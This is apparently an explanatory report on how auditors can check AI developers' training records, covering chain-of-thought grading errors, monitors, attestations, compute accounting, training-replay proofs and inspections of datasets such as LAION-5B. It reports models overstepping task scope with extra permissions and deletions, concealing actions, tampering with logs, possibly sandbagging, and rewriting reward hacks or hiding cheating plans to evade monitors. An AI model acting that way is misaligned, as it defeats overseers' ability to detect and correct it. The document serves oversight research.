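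Even where signs exist, there is too much data for people to read, so developers have other models read it. Anthropic tested a key component of its monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks, and the component detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. It was unreliable at spotting a model that did only the graded part of a task, and it missed a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make them less conspicuous. After up to ten rounds in which the model could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic calls this test unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. Still, an auditor who relies on a similar automated reader should expect similar gaps.

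Even an auditor who read the data completely and accurately wouldn't know what the model will generalise from it. When Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, the model sometimes took risky steps to get round obstacles. Staff had seen loosely similar reward hacking during training, but they weren't sure how it would carry over to real use. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour mainly to accidental misgeneralisation, and wouldn't expect to find direct evidence of that in the training data. Its staff underestimated the risk even though they had the data, the monitor and the model. An auditor who finds bad examples in the data therefore has good reason to test for a particular fault, but finding none is only weak grounds for reassurance.

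### Method records

Reinforcement learning takes place in "environments", each with a task, tools for doing it and a grader. To find out what training rewarded, an auditor can read the model's instructions and the grader's code, and look for ways to score well without doing what the instructions ask. Anthropic does this kind of check before training. It found and fixed many problems in Mythos Preview's environments but missed some, and it hasn't measured how effective the check is.

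An auditor who arrives after training has the advantage that the model's attempts and their scores are already on file. A loophole in a grader has no effect if the model never used it. The auditor can sort the attempts by score and read the highest-scoring ones to see which loopholes the model used and roughly how often training rewarded it for using them.

The list of environments matters as well as their contents. Anthropic searched its environments for any that might encourage a model to seek power. It checked whether each environment rewarded goals that extended beyond the task into the wider world, and whether gaining resources or influence would help a model score well. No environment scored highly on these criteria, and staff who reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand found nothing concerning. An outside auditor could repeat the search with different criteria, but would need every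 environment, because any missing one could reward the behavior the auditor was looking for.

The records of one training run also may not go back far enough to show where a fault began. Developers often use earlier models to write training examples or grade attempts, so a fault can pass from one model to the next. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous Claude models. Those models had learned from older ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend that developers be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. An auditor could use a record of those uses to trace a problem across generations of models.

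Method records can also show whether graders saw the chain of thought, which many safety checks depend on reading. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers used one model to monitor another's reasoning and caught it planning to cheat, sometimes in words as plain as "Let's hack". When they penalised such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model's chain of thought no longer revealed its intentions.

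If a grader reads a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought and lowers the score, the model can improve its score by not cheating, or by cheating without writing down the plan. When cheating is the easier way to complete the task, training may well favour the second option. An auditor who later reads a harmless-looking chain of thought therefore needs to know whether training penalised such plans.

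### Internal evaluations

Brundage and colleagues note that public information about AI tests rarely includes the exact test conditions, or enough detail for a reader to judge whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. An auditor with the full log of tests can match each published figure to a run and ask about the runs that were not published.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of passing a safety test on any one run. After five independent runs, the chance that it has passed at least once is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If the company published only a successful run, the result would be real but misleading. The log would contain the other four runs. Staff may have innocent reasons to discard a run, such as a crash or a faulty scoring program, so the auditor also needs to know why they discarded it and whether they had already seen the score.

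When a test measures a dangerous ability, a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Records of the prompts they tried, the tools and computing power they gave the model, the number of attempts and any fine-tuning help show how hard they tried. Anthropic's account of SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task unnoticed, describes the kind of effort an auditor would look for. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with a long chain of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Staff had searched for prompts that would raise the rate and had tried a version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests, which did slightly worse.

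Mythos Preview had not been fine-tuned on the task itself and could probably tell that it was taking a test, so it may have been holding back. Fine-tuning could address this, but Anthropic thinks that training the model directly against a monitor would make it unrealistically good at keeping secrets. The test may also have been too hard in one respect, because the secret was in the prompt, where the model could easily reveal it by accident. An auditor who knew this would not treat 3.8% as the most the model could do.

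Results from earlier checkpoints can reveal behaviour that the released model no longer shows. Anthropic reports that, in rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview actively concealed what they were doing. An auditor can order each test's results by checkpoint and compare any sudden change with the dates when staff altered the training. If a model stops cheating on a test just after staff add training tasks that look like the test, the auditor should try a different test.

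It would also help auditors to know whether the model had become better at recognising tests over the same period, since that could explain an improvement too. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking this ability and setting thresholds at which it should block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

A company's tests cover only the situations its staff thought of. The most worrying behaviour in Mythos Preview's early trials appeared during complex internal use, not in Anthropic's test suite, and OpenAI had the same experience with its long-running model. Auditors who ask only for test results could miss such behaviour, so they should also ask for incident reports from internal use.

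### Records of safety-training decisions

In early trials of Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff saw the model give itself extra permissions, delete things while cleaning up, use destructive workarounds and go beyond the scope of its task. Anthropic then added training environments that provoked and penalised these behaviours. Some began with the misbehaviour already in the transcript, so that the model would learn to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse. The new environments gave no reward for finishing the task, because such a reward might have taught the model to misbehave more discreetly.

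An auditor could learn from the tickets and approval notes for a change made to fix a model's failures which failures staff had seen, how serious they thought these were and which remedies they rejected. It is harder to learn whether the change removed the cause. If staff trained the model on the failed cases, the change may have removed only the behaviour that the tests measured.

Anthropic tries to avoid superficial repairs by keeping three sets of material apart. Its monitoring and audits are held out, so staff don't train on them or use them to tune a repair. When staff find a problem this way, they build a small separate test that reproduces it and try repairs against that test. The training data for the repair comes from a third source. An auditor could check this separation using the dates of each version of a repair and the tests that staff ran between versions. If staff ran the held-out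 audit after each of twenty versions and kept the version that did best, the audit would no longer be an independent check, even though nobody had trained on it.

Experiments provide the strongest evidence about a cause. Anthropic found that one of its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance between training datasets, which had made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They showed that these features affected how often it refused, and then corrected the imbalance without training on any requests about AI safety research. Fewer refusals of those requests would be good evidence that they had found the cause.

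The explanation for Mythos Preview's risky workarounds is less certain. Anthropic believes that a gap in the range of training situations was an important cause, and that mistakes in the training environments may have contributed. An auditor could use decision records to confirm that staff believed this at the time, but not that they were right. Testing the explanation would require training versions of the model with and without the suspected cause, which could be very expensive. A cheaper option is to test the repaired model in situations unlike the ones used for the repair. Anthropic did not try to reproduce the original internal uses in its new environments, so an improvement in those uses would be evidence that the repair had generalised.

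Decision records can also cover problems that a company chose not to fix. Anthropic has deliberately not trained away some behaviours, such as whistleblowing by its models, because it hasn't studied their causes closely enough. Without that explanation, an auditor who found one of these behaviours might reasonably conclude that the company had overlooked it.

New procedures at OpenAI should produce more records like these. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The long-term goal is a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Several senior managers should review the case, each with the power to veto the run, IT之家 reports. By November, the company had introduced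 safety cases and required a safety review before a model advanced to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An auditor could see what evidence the reviewers had when they approved a run and whether anyone objected.

People who write such documents know others will read them, and may leave out doubts they mentioned to a colleague. Interviews can fill some gaps. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) count staff interviews, incident records and internal test outputs as evidence of how a company operates in practice. They also expect findings about governance to stay valid longer than findings about a model, because companies change their lines of authority less often than their models. An auditor's conclusion about who can stop a training run might therefore remain valid through several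 model releases.

### A worked claim: graders did not see the chain of thought

Guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, according to The Indian Express. Suppose a developer tells an auditor that it followed this rule in a particular training run, so graders did not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. That claim bears on one of the statements Apollo Research is to assess at OpenAI, which is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable (quoted by thezvi).

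An auditor can't establish what the grader read by asking the model, because the model never receives that text and its answer would be a guess. The model's behaviour doesn't settle the question either. Its chain of thought may show no plan to cheat because the model had none, or because training taught it to leave such plans out.

Measuring how well a model controls its reasoning doesn't solve this problem. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify its chain of thought in 60.9% of cases, on reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Exposure to graders could explain an increase like this, but so could greater general ability.

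The auditor's first job is to make the claim precise. "Graders" should include programs, language models with a rubric, and preference models, which score answers by how much people would probably like them. "Chain of thought" needs a definition because some models do part of their thinking in the final answer, where graders are supposed to read it. The phrase "during reinforcement learning" excludes supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic used filters that could see the chain of thought to select some examples for Mythos Preview's supervised fine-tuning, and a developer could do the same without making the claim false.

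| Evidence | What the auditor does | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Grader code | Follows the code that assembles each grader's input | A route by which the reasoning reaches a grader |
| Run configuration | Lists every environment and grader version in the run, and matches each to the code | A setting that passes on the whole transcript, or a grader nobody has checked |
| Logs of grader inputs | Compares each input with the reasoning from the same attempt | Reasoning text in an input |
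| A rerun of the grader | Changes only the reasoning in a stored attempt, then scores it again | A change in score larger than the grader's normal variation |
| Interviews | Asks the people who built the environments what rule they followed and how they checked it | A known exception, or a team that hadn't heard of the rule |

The logs are the most direct evidence, because code and configuration only show what should have happened. An auditor can use an n-gram overlap search here too, checking the grader's input for phrases from the model's reasoning just as they would check training documents for test questions. The search will raise some false alarms, since a model's final answer often repeats phrases from its reasoning.

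Developers have broken this rule by accident. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected office tasks, tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

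Finding an error on this scale shouldn't take long. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, estimates that a person who read 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught it, if they knew what to look for. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance that 100 random inputs include at least one is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%.

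Smaller errors are harder to find this way. Redwood also describes an error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. An auditor who checked 100 samples at random would have had at most a 1% chance of seeing an affected one, and would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance. It makes more sense to search all the logs automatically, or to sample each environment and each stage of training separately. If a faulty environment exposes the reasoning every time, one input from each environment is enough to find the fault.

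Interviews would help to explain an even earlier case, in which graders also saw the chain of thought of Claude Opus 4. Redwood's reading is that Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. An auditor who looked only at code might have reported a bug when staff had no agreed rule to follow.

OpenAI has had a similar problem. It built a system to detect graders with access to the chain of thought and found several when it ran the system on past training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which assesses OpenAI's own account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little damage, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a measure of how well monitors could use the model's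 reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, but pointed out that these results could not exclude an effect from a small number of attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 attempts in a million across the training (the review gives a figure ten times too high). Average scores would change too little to notice, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer considered this unlikely. Whether so few attempts could matter depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI kept confidential for commercial reasons. An outside auditor with the training logs would know that total and could make a better estimate.

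The same limitation applies to the rerun in the table. Large changes in score would be strong evidence that the grader used the reasoning. If the scores don't change, the grader may have received the reasoning but not used it, or the sample may not have included the rare statements that affect its scores. The auditor can rule out access to the reasoning only by checking the grader's inputs.

Even if the claim is true, the chain of thought may be unreliable for other reasons. Redwood mentions training on the outputs of earlier models, and a spillover effect in which rewards for the final answer also change how a model reasons. It warns against focusing too much on accidental exposure, because these other effects may well be larger. So an auditor who has confirmed the claim still needs to test whether a monitor can use the model's reasoning to predict what it does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain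 of thought monitorability* calls this property "monitorability" and reports that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce it meaningfully. Later tests of Astra were less encouraging. Financial Express reports that the model produced no chain of thought in some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings.

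## How can an auditor tell whether the records are true and complete?

A developer decides which records an auditor receives, and those records can mislead in three ways. Some may be false, such as a log of grader inputs edited to remove the chain of thought. Some may be missing, such as the files from a training run that the developer never mentioned. Or the records may all be genuine, and complete for the period or topic the developer chose, while the problem lies just outside it. An auditor can detect an edited log by comparing it with an untouched copy. That comparison won't reveal a run that left nothing in the files, and carefully selected genuine records will pass any test of authenticity.

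This can happen even if the developer is honest. The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came close to all three problems. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, so a log could have been wrong without anyone at the company altering it. According to METR (2026), the outside investigators noted in their second report that their set of transcripts had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August to work with a fuller set. OpenAI also defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. That may well have been the right period, but an investigator who examines only those dates can't find out what the agents were doing on 6 July. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, says the investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication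 and did not set out to confirm it.

### Asking the developer to vouch for the facts

Attestation is the weakest remedy and the easiest to arrange. METR relied on it when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, asking the company to complete an "assurance checklist".

METR needed the checklist because its own tests could not rule out that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. It had estimated that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two and a quarter hours, which was in line with earlier models and far below the level METR considered dangerous. METR had another AI model review 789 of the runs, which turned up no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. But staff who read some of the runs saw that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach. METR concluded that GPT-5 could have faked its results undetected only if there had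 been an unlikely jump in its abilities, in the tools available to it, or in how much its visible reasoning left out. Only OpenAI could say whether anything in the training pointed to such a jump.

OpenAI summarises the answers in the system card it published with the model. The last column of the table below lists what METR still had to take on trust.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted, in summary | What remained on trust |
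|---|---|---|
| Training gave GPT-5 no incentive to hide information or mislead evaluators | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning in the chain of thought | That staff had checked every grader, and that indirect pressure was negligible |
| GPT-5 was not much better than earlier models at sandbagging or sabotaging research | METR's results fit the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to expect the reasoning to be harder to monitor | OpenAI's compute figures |
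| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | That OpenAI had looked, and that the people answering knew what others had found |

According to the system card, this kind of background information made METR much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also says the checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Readers of the published evaluation have less information, because METR redacted the checklist's exact language and some of its details. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, confirmed the redactions but said they didn't affect the conclusions.

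Words like "known", "direct" and "particular reason" limit what a developer is promising. A company that has never looked for contradictory evidence can truthfully state that it knows of none, so an auditor can ask what staff did to look for it.

METR gave Anthropic a checklist as part of its review of the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the list but not Anthropic's answers. In one item, METR asked the company to confirm that nobody had seen the model sandbag at any point in training, including in earlier checkpoints, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it. Another item covered computation between one visible word and the next, because a model that did a great deal of it could reason without showing that reasoning in its text.

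METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it had withheld nothing that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. This partly addresses the problem of omission, because a developer that signs such a confirmation and leaves out something important has made a false statement. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

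Anthropic first indicated on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that anyone lied. The people who filled in the checklist apparently didn't know enough about the training, and METR would have relied on their doubtful answer if it hadn't asked for details.

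In its November 2025 evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed the company's assurances and said explicitly that it was assuming they were true and had not verified them independently. One assurance in METR's summary refers to GPT-5's reasoning rather than the new model's. This is probably left over from the earlier table, but a reader can't tell which model OpenAI meant.

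### Comparing sources

An auditor can test an attestation against a source that whoever wrote it didn't control. METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether they would describe the training the same way. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

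One interview gives an auditor very little evidence. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong and would mention it if asked, interviewing one of them at random would expose the error 10% of the time, and interviewing twenty would expose it 88% of the time. Volunteers aren't a random sample, and someone worried about their job may not volunteer. How freely staff can speak also depends on the terms the company sets.

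Logs written during the work are usually better evidence than answers written for an auditor, because whoever wrote them didn't know what the auditor would later ask. The same event also tends to leave records in several places. If a company runs an extra round of reinforcement learning, the system that assigns jobs to chips records it, the storage system holds new checkpoints, and engineers probably discuss the results. Someone who wanted to hide the run would have to alter all of these consistently. The auditor can check that the records agree by tracing a checkpoint back to the job that produced it and a job forward to its outputs.

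A developer can make later edits detectable by giving the auditor a hash of each day's log. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. The auditor doesn't need to see the log then. If the developer hands it over a year later, the auditor recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. A match shows that nobody has changed the log since it was hashed, but the log may already have been wrong or incomplete. AI agents might also tamper with a log before it is hashed, so the system should write its logs somewhere that the agents have no permission to change.

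An auditor who can search the company's systems can make these comparisons more easily than one who has to request each document. The METR researchers who joined Anthropic in October 2026 have internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic is also encouraging employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. An auditor with this access can come across a record that nobody thought to offer, or notice that a document cites one that is missing from the files.

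### Accounting for the computing power

Undeclared training runs are hard to find in documents, but they use chips and electricity. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation in the information auditors should be able to see. Auditors can use it to check whether the records are complete.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips available for training, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. The developer declares one large run that took 5 million chip-hours, smaller experiments that took 1.4 million, and 300,000 lost to repairs and idle time. That leaves 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7% of the total, unexplained. There may be an innocent reason, such as an unlisted failed run, but the auditor now has a specific question to ask. The auditor can also use the size of the model and the amount of training data to estimate how many chip-hours the declared run should have needed.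 If the developer reports far more, the run may have included something else.

The auditor needs computing totals from a source other than the developer's own summary. Electricity bills and invoices from cloud companies are useful because an outside firm issued them. Accounts of computing use can still miss chips that the developer rented through another company. They also show only that a job ran, not what the model learned from it, so a developer could list a forbidden run as a routine experiment.

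Small runs are a more serious problem. A fine-tuning job that uses eight chips for a day takes 192 chip-hours, less than 0.003% of the total in the example, which is too little for this kind of accounting to detect. Yet the experiments with fine-tuning attacks showed that a small dataset can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. Compute accounts are therefore much better for detecting an undeclared large model than an undeclared change to a declared one.

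The compute figure that mattered most in METR's review of Anthropic was also harder to check than a total of chip-hours. Part of the case for low risk was that Opus 4 was not a dramatic advance on its predecessor, and Anthropic supported this with an estimate of the increase in "effective compute". Effective compute is the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it includes gains from better methods as well as from more chips. Anthropic explained how it had estimated the gains from better methods, and said whether the model's final score on a coding test was consistent with projections from early in its reinforcement learning. METR could not directly verify the estimates, and chip records would have helped with only part of the calculation.

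### Repeating part of the training

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on anyone's account of a training run can repeat part of the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the general problem "Proof-of-Training-Data". A developer claims that a particular dataset produced a finished model. The auditor wants a procedure that nearly always accepts a true claim and nearly always rejects a false one, even when the developer has had plenty of time and computing power to prepare a forgery.

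In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the developer gives the auditor a "training transcript" made up of the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints. The auditor could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would have to spend as much on computing as all of them together. A cheaper method, taken from earlier research, is to repeat only some of the segments between checkpoints.

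To check a segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at its start, trains it on the listed data in the listed order, and compares the result with the next checkpoint the developer reported. The error is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the average distance they moved from the starting checkpoint. If each set moved 10 units and they ended up 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed tolerance.

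Suppose the developer has falsified 5% of the segments, and the auditor picks segments at random after receiving the transcript. The chance that 60 checks all miss the falsified segments is 0.95^60, or about 5%. If the run has 1,000 segments of equal length, those checks take about 6% of the compute used for the original training. If the developer has falsified only one of the 1,000 segments, the same 60 checks would miss it 94% of the time.

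Choi and colleagues therefore looked for tests that need less computation, which an auditor can run on every segment to decide which ones to repeat. Their main test relies on an effect they found in language models. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage slightly better than it predicts similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The auditor samples 1% of the data from each segment and checks whether the advantage appears at the right checkpoint. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

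The tests caught several kinds of forgery. In one, the developer joins the beginning of an honest run to the end of a different run, which may have used forbidden data. The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no sign of memorizing the earlier data. A forger can hide the jump by blending the checkpoints on either side of it to create fake intermediate ones, but these don't show the memorization of recent data that real training produces. The researchers could also detect when a developer claimed more data than it used, even if it skipped only 5% of a segment.

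Another part of the scheme stops a developer from working backwards from a finished model. Otherwise a forger could claim that training began from "random" weights that were in fact close to the final ones, or order harmless data so that training produces the weights the forger wants. Choi and colleagues have the developer derive both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Anyone who later substitutes a different dataset gets a different order, which no longer matches the checkpoints. The developer has to follow this procedure from the start of training, so an auditor can't add it afterwards.

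### What a repeated run can miss

Two training runs on the same data never produce identical weights, because of small, unavoidable variations in how the hardware does the calculations. An auditor who repeats the training therefore has to tolerate some difference between the two sets of weights. If the tolerance is too strict, honest developers fail, and if it is too loose, a forger can make changes undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't detect small alterations to the weights, which could be enough to insert a backdoor.

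The researchers also simulated a more ordinary problem, in which a developer secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% of computer code from a different one. The memory test missed the addition because an auditor can't test for passages that aren't on the list. However, the weights changed more than usual in that segment, and repeating the segment exposed the addition. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still escape detection, so the method couldn't yet identify copyright violations or a backdoor planted with a small number of examples.

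The transcript also covers only the run the developer declares. A developer could give an auditor an honest record of pretraining, then train the model further before release. To rule this out, the auditor has to confirm that the released weights are identical to the last checkpoint in the transcript. If they aren't, the auditor needs a transcript for each later stage.

The scheme doesn't fit some later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. There the data includes the model's own attempts, so nobody can fix the dataset and its order in advance, and the protection against working backwards no longer applies. An auditor might still repeat one update from saved attempts and scores, but would have to trust that the saved attempts were the real ones. Many of safety auditors' questions, such as whether graders saw the chain of thought, are about this stage.

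Scale and hardware are further obstacles. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, with 124 million weights and about 8.8 billion tokens (words and word fragments), and also tested published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion weights. Leading commercial models are far larger. The memory effect grew stronger with model size, which is encouraging, but it seemed weaker near the end of training. The auditor also needs hardware similar to the developer's. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead repeat a segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, so that the auditor has only a short stretch to check. In either case, the auditor would probably have to handle the developer's data, code and weights on a machine that both sides trust, such as a secure enclave.

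### Proofs, signatures and deliberate deception

A cryptographic proof would in principle be stronger evidence than any sample of segments. The training software would produce a proof that it had carried out the stated computation on the stated data, and the auditor could check the proof without repeating the computation. Choi and colleagues rejected this approach in 2023 as impractically slow, so they used tests that a clever forger might still defeat.

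Signed logs are a less demanding idea. The training hardware would sign a record of each job with a secret key that the developer's staff couldn't reach, so an auditor could detect any later change to the record. The auditor would have to trust the hardware's maker. A signature or proof also applies only to its own run, so the auditor would still need the compute accounts to look for other runs.

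Brundage and colleagues use a scale of four assurance levels to describe how far auditors had got by January 2026. The first, which they call the peak of current practice, relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and depend less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out deception serious enough to affect the conclusions only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

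METR similarly admitted that in its 2025 review of Anthropic, it had to assume the company was answering many of its questions in good faith. It also acknowledged that its methods at the time would not be reliable against a developer trying to game the review.

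## What has inspection of training data found?

Outsiders have searched AI training data mainly when its compilers published it or a court made a company give access. They have found images of child abuse, identity documents and millions of copyrighted articles, most of which they could not have found by questioning a model. The court cases have also revealed companies' internal messages, which contain information missing from the data.

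### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. LAION, a non-profit, compiled it from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and the developers of the Stable Diffusion image generators trained them on parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel investigated how much child sexual abuse material LAION-5B contained. Thiel was then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online harm.

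The law doesn't allow researchers to search for abuse images and requires them to report any they come across, as Thiel explains in Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). So instead of looking at the images, his team sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, computes a fingerprint from it and compares this with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Copies with small changes still match.

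Checking the whole dataset at PhotoDNA's default limit of five queries a second would have taken about 37 years, so the team began with the images that LAION's software had rated most likely to be sexually explicit. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff were allowed to view them and could rule out false matches. It then used numerical descriptions of the images' content to find hundreds of thousands of others that resembled the confirmed ones, to check with PhotoDNA.

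This method finds only images already catalogued. To look for uncatalogued ones, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring images to the Canadian centre. The team also compared exact fingerprints (hashes) stored in the dataset with a list from the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, though these hashes match only unaltered copies.

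The study found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links the team checked were dead, so a developer who downloaded the images earlier might have trained on more of this material. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he found.

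LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. Using 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and others from Thiel, it found 2,236 suspect links, including Thiel's 1,008. If it had removed only these, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of links to abuse images. LAION (2024) therefore removed about 65 million entries in all, to hide the suspect links among harmless ones. It released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

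LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. Its search had one advantage over Thiel's. LAION had computed fingerprints for the images in early 2023, so it could check links that had since died. But the search relied on exact matches with known images, so it would have missed altered copies and anything the organisations hadn't catalogued. The figure is therefore an upper bound only on the known abuse material in the dataset.

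Prompting an image generator would not have shown whether its training data contained abuse images. A model that can produce such images may have combined what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography, and the Stanford report doesn't claim that the abuse images drastically changed the output. In many countries, an auditor who ran this test would also be creating illegal material.

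The LAION dataset alone doesn't show what a particular model was trained on. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). To check how well the filter worked, an auditor would need the filtered set, or the filter and a copy of the images as they were at the time.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

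In a 2025 audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Rachel Hong and colleagues examined a sample of about 0.1% of CommonPool, another open dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. They found credit cards, passports and job applications, as well as faces that the compilers' blurring software had missed.

Sampling worked because personal information is common on the web. It would have been nearly useless for Thiel, because a random 0.1% of LAION-5B would contain only about one of his 1,008 confirmed images. To find images that rare, an auditor needs a list of known examples or a good way to choose where to look.

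An auditor who only queried a model trained on CommonPool would struggle to reach the same finding. If the model generated a picture of a passport, the auditor would have to find the original to know whether the name on it belonged to a real person.

### News articles in OpenAI's data

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. In February 2024 it asked for documents showing how OpenAI had used the articles, and other newspapers suing OpenAI later asked for a list of everything in the training data. OpenAI offered to let the publishers' lawyers and experts inspect the data instead.

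A group of authors suing OpenAI in California had agreed to similar inspections. According to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), they could examine the data only at the company's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet or network connection. Visitors had to show identification and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes but not copy training data into them. Futurism described this as the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see its training data.

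The news publishers agreed on a protocol with OpenAI on 4 October 2024 and started their inspection a few days later. OpenAI gave them several hundred terabytes of text and a powerful virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) to search it. In a joint letter to the court dated 1 November, The New York Times and Daily News (2024) reported that their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days searching and had found millions of the publishers' works, but didn't know how many more there were.

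The same letter contains both sides' accounts of the technical problems. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week, and of software that OpenAI had refused to install or installed badly. OpenAI replied that the publishers' consultants had overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches, and that the interruptions stopped once they managed the machine's resources properly.

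On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. The publishers had spent over 150 hours searching since the start of the month, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their folder structure. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's setup and had wrongly stored their results on a temporary drive. The publishers told the court they had no reason to believe the erasure was deliberate. The training data was unharmed. An auditor who works on a developer's machine should keep a separate copy of the results if the terms allow it.

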